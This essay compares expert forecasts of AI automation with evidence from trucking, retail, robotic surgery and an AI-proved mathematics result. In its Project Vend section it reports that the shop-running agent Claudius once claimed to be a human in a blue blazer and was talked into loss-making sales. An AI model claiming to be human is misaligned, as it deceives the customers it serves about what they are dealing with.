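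The agency does adjust its projections when it is clear where a technology is heading. In the early 2000s, with digital cameras already replacing film, it projected that employment among photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. Employment actually fell by about 67%, from 86,300 jobs to 28,800. The Bureau's caution worked for truck drivers, but here it led the Bureau to underestimate a change it had correctly seen coming. Machovec and colleagues say their methods are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change, so a projection of steady employment is weak evidence against a sudden change.

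The Bureau's success with truck drivers also doesn't count against the AI researchers. Driverless trucks turned out not to be ready, but the Bureau was projecting employment, and its doubts were mainly about regulation and public safety, which the survey excluded.

AI experts expect job losses eventually. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, they were far more likely than the public to say that AI would lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers. AI Impacts asked a different question, which was when the occupation would be fully automatable. If machines took over the long highway routes and left local delivery to people, there could be many fewer drivers before that happened. The experts may also be no better than the public at judging how much freight there will be, or how quickly haulage firms will replace their trucks.

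## Shop automation and robotic surgery compared with the forecasts

Driverless trucks already do the central part of a truck driver's job, but most shop automation replaces cashiers, not the retail salespeople AI Impacts asked about. By December 2026, software could do much of a salesperson's talking, but people still did nearly all the handling of goods. Surgical robots had performed short stretches of operations on animals and animal organs without a surgeon steering them, but in hospitals surgeons remained in control. AI had also solved a famous mathematical problem that respondents had expected it to solve long after it could do the jobs of both truck drivers and retail salespeople.

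### Salespeople and cashiers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retail Sales Workers* lists seven typical duties of retail salespeople: greeting customers, recommending products, explaining their benefits, answering questions, showing how products work, announcing promotions and taking payment. Salespeople may also stock shelves, arrange deliveries, keep the area tidy and watch for theft. Taking payment is their main overlap with cashiers, which the Bureau treats as a separate occupation.

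Self-checkout doesn't automate even the cashier's whole job, since customers scan and bag the goods themselves. Several retailers have also cut back on it. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, began removing the machines from nearly all its shops in late 2023 and said customers preferred to deal with staff. In 2024 Target limited self-checkout to ten items in most of its American stores, and Dollar General, which was losing stock, took the machines out of about 12,000 stores. Respondents to the survey were told to ignore a pure preference for human company, but lost stock is relevant to the survey's test because a machine that lets more goods leave unpaid is doing the job worse.

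Amazon's "Just Walk Out" system removes the checkout. Cameras and shelf sensors record what each customer takes, and Amazon charges the customer afterwards. Amazon opened the first such shop to the public in Seattle in 2018. In April 2024 it said it would drop the system from its larger Fresh supermarkets in the United States, and in January 2026 it announced that it would close its Fresh and Go stores but keep selling the system to other businesses. The closures could reflect Amazon's troubles as a grocer as much as any fault in the system. Customers get little sales advice when buying food such as sandwiches, so even a flawless system would have automated almost none of a salesperson's job.

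Shopping assistants built on language models come much closer to that job. Amazon began testing its assistant, Rufus, in February 2024, and in September 2025 OpenAI let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. These assistants can compare hundreds of products in seconds, which no shop worker can do, but they can't fetch another size from the stockroom or show a customer how a pushchair folds. Sales through assistants are also a poor measure of whether they are "better" than shop workers, because people also buy online for price and convenience.

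Respondents seem to have thought the whole job of a retail salesperson harder to automate than some of its parts. In the chart by Grace and colleagues, two related tasks come before the job: telephone banking, which resembles answering customers' questions, and folding laundry as well as a typical clothing store employee.

### An AI agent in charge of a shop

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have tested whether an AI agent can run a small business. The agent, a version of Claude named Claudius, ran a shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. Anthropic's first report, *Project Vend* (June 2025), concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and it lost money, partly because staff talked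 it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

The second report, *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, described a much better business. Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent a customer database and a web browser, and let it see what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Some of the biggest gains came from making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

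A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Since both agents used the same model, they shared many blind spots.

The agents also made odd business decisions. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

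Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. Such training is a handicap in sales, where a worker has to please customers without giving in on price. But the second phase used models from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since, so these problems are weak evidence about what an agent could do by the end of 2026.

People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves throughout Project Vend, and a better language model alone would not have changed that. The project is better evidence about shop managers than about salespeople because it tested buying and pricing, which salespeople often don't do, and left out the demonstrating, fetching and tidying that are part of their job.

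A robot that did those things would also have to be cheap. The median American retail salesperson earned $17.03 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, covering one position in a shop that opens 70 hours a week costs about $62,000 a year in wages. The robot's purchase, maintenance and software would have to cost no more per year than those wages plus benefits. That doesn't look impossible, but the robot would have to replace the worker completely, because a shop that still needed a person whenever a customer wanted to try on a boot would be paying for both.

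### Employment and online sales

The United States had 3,998,100 retail salespeople in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 3,984,100 in 2035, a fall of about a third of one percent. The Bureau expects online competition to reduce demand for salespeople, but it also expects many people to keep visiting shops and needing help there. O*NET's *Browse by Industry* also gave the official outlook for salespeople from 2024 to 2034 as "little or no change", but it showed a decline for cashiers, which fits the pattern of shop automation so far.

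As with truck drivers, the Bureau's projection doesn't contradict the AI researchers' forecast, because a machine could become good and cheap enough in 2034 and still be rare in shops a year later.

Employment could fall quickly after that, even without mass layoffs. The Bureau expects about 550,600 openings a year for retail sales workers, a group of 4.27 million that also includes people who sell spare parts. Most of those openings would come from workers leaving. If shops stopped hiring, the workforce could shrink by roughly an eighth in the first year.

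Online sales can reduce the number of retail salespeople even if no machine can do their job. Suppose a town has ten shoe shops with five salespeople each, and two close because customers have started buying online. Ten jobs disappear, but the other forty salespeople do the same work as before. The online customer reads reviews instead of asking for advice, a warehouse worker finds the box and a driver delivers it. Nobody measures the customer's feet, and if the shoes don't fit, the customer sends them back. Some of the salesperson's work has passed to software, some to the customer and other workers, and some no longer happens.

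A fall in the number of salespeople would therefore be poor evidence that the forecast had come true. Better evidence would be a shop where machines did all of a salesperson's work, served customers at least as well, and cost less. All the shops described here are far from meeting that standard.

### Robots that surgeons steer

Surgical robots are already common, but surgeons control almost all of them. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025. The surgeon decides what to cut and sits at a console, while the robot's arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements inside the patient, so these robots are not "unaided".

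Researchers often rate surgical robots on a scale from level 0 (fully manual control) to level 5 (complete autonomy). *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* compares this scale to the levels for self-driving cars. Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

Several of the clearances and first operations of 2026 involved robots that surgeons control. In January the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the newest da Vinci robot for several heart procedures, according to Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck*. In February a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic removed a prostate in the first commercial US operation with Medtronic's Hugo robot, according to the Vattikuti Foundation's *Medtronic Has First-in-US 'Hugo' Commercial Procedure* (2026). In September, Nordqvist's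 *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026) found that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals.

In July 2026, ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* reported on operations by humanoid robots. Despite their humanlike appearance, surgeons were controlling the robots remotely. The team had to recalibrate them several times during surgery, which made the procedures much slower than with specialized machines, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. One of the team's later goals is an autonomous assistant that might fetch tools or clean the operating room.

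Some robots used on human patients are more automated. Horizon Surgical's cataract robot uses AI to identify tissues inside the eye and guide the arms safely, and a surgeon has operated with it in a first human trial, according to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*. In April 2026 a surgical team in Virginia used a robotic "autopilot" in a spine operation. BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Robot Autopilot Used in World-First Spine Surgery* (2026) cites large reductions in radiation and repeat surgery, but those figures come from earlier robotic systems, not the autopilot.

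### Operations without a surgeon's hands on the controls

The best-known autonomous operation came from Johns Hopkins University in July 2025. Researchers there trained a system called SRT-H on recordings of earlier procedures. One part of the system processes the video and generates short instructions in words, and another converts each instruction into movements of a da Vinci robot's arms.

Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reported eight gallbladder removals, each made up of 17 tasks, with 100% accuracy. That seems to overstate how much of the operation the robot did. *ImitateCholec*, a training dataset for the same operation, divides the clipping and cutting phase alone into 17 tasks. In that phase, the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, but still has to free the gallbladder from the liver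 afterward.

The robot operated on organs from dead animals. It corrected itself when it missed an instrument placement and coped when the researchers hid the tissue with blood-like dye. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the system as needing "only routine help from humans". This is impressive, but dead organs don't bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

Eight successes are also very few. A robot that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Suppose surgeons caused a certain serious injury in one operation out of 300, a round figure for illustration. A robot would then need about 900 operations without that injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

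Yee and colleagues have since tested a learned system on live rabbits. They fixed small sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four rabbits. They trained a control program on 849 of these recordings, 135 minutes in all, and then ran it on two robot arms in four other rabbits. The program finished the operation in three, including cutting the tissue with an electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm just after the surgeon handed over control, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

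Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. The surgeon still placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the program which phase came next. The team had built software to recognize the phases, but in the live animals its identifications matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. The program was in control for 34 seconds in the first rabbit, 17 in the second and 15 in the third.

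Their other tests give some reason for caution about laboratory results. In a simulator, some designs predicted the surgeon's movements more accurately than others but pushed dangerously hard on the tissue or the entry point much more often. Practice on dead rabbits also stopped helping once the program had enough recordings from live ones. Success on dead organs may therefore be a weak guide to performance in patients, though one small experiment can't settle that.

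The sensors may matter more than the operations, because they could record how surgeons move the hand-held instruments still used in most minimally invasive surgery. Nobody normally records these movements. If hospitals started to, researchers could have far more training data than robots alone provide.

These experiments do not cover most of the surgeon's job. A surgeon must also diagnose the patient, decide whether an operation is worth the risk and explain it. During the operation, the surgeon must reach the right place safely, notice when the plan is wrong and stop unexpected bleeding, and afterwards must recognize complications. AI may well take over some of the diagnosis and planning before robots can handle an emergency inside the abdomen, but the survey's test covers all of these tasks.

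The forecast for surgeons reaches 50% only after 2053, and the evidence here doesn't suggest that this is decades too late, or that it is too early. In 2026, a robot can remove a rabbit's appendix with help. That could plausibly lead to an autonomous surgeon by 2045, but there could also still be none by 2065.

### Why mathematics came first

The survey's respondents expected AI to be able to do the jobs of truck drivers and retail salespeople in the 2030s and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem around 2050. AI has already solved such a problem. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked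 proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

Grace and colleagues defined this milestone strictly, requiring a machine given a list of famous unsolved problems to solve one "without more input from humans". The main doubt about the Navier–Stokes result is whether it met that condition. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts he had typed into its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If the crucial idea came from Buckmaster, a strict reader could say that the agents had extra human input. Even so, machines came far closer to the milestone within three years than a forecast of 27 years would suggest.

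The survey used different tests for the mathematics milestone and the jobs, which makes them harder to compare. The mathematics milestone only requires solving one problem once, at any cost. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours. A robot salesperson, by contrast, has to perform well every day and cost less than a shop worker.

Wiring a new home is a fairer comparison with the mathematics, because the survey used the same form of question for both. Respondents were asked when a machine could install the electrical wiring from a one-sentence instruction, again without further human input. They expected this before the mathematics too. There is no sign yet of a robot that can do it, so differences in wording can't fully explain why respondents got the order wrong.

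Mathematics has at least two advantages over physical work. A computer can check a proof, and thousands of agents can try different approaches at once without breaking anything. Yee and colleagues had 135 minutes of recordings from live rabbits, and they needed another rabbit each time they ran their program on a live animal. Shop robots would be easier to train, since a dropped shoe does no harm, but they would still have to learn to handle a huge variety of objects with customers in the way.

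Some later forecasts leave out physical work. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs. The definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labor. It excludes surgeons and truck drivers, and probably salespeople.

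Even so, the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they would agree, the median date was 2050. Together, these answers imply a 50% chance by roughly the late 2050s, but the estimate is imprecise because it combines medians from separate questions. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected machines to do every task, including physical ones, by 2047. The panel's question also required its members to agree, which could take years after the AI arrived.

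The panel seems to have underestimated AI's near-term progress on software tasks. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, double the figure from when the survey opened. Faster progress on software could speed up robotics by helping researchers design and train robots, but it would not by itself provide more recordings of live surgery or a cheap robot hand.
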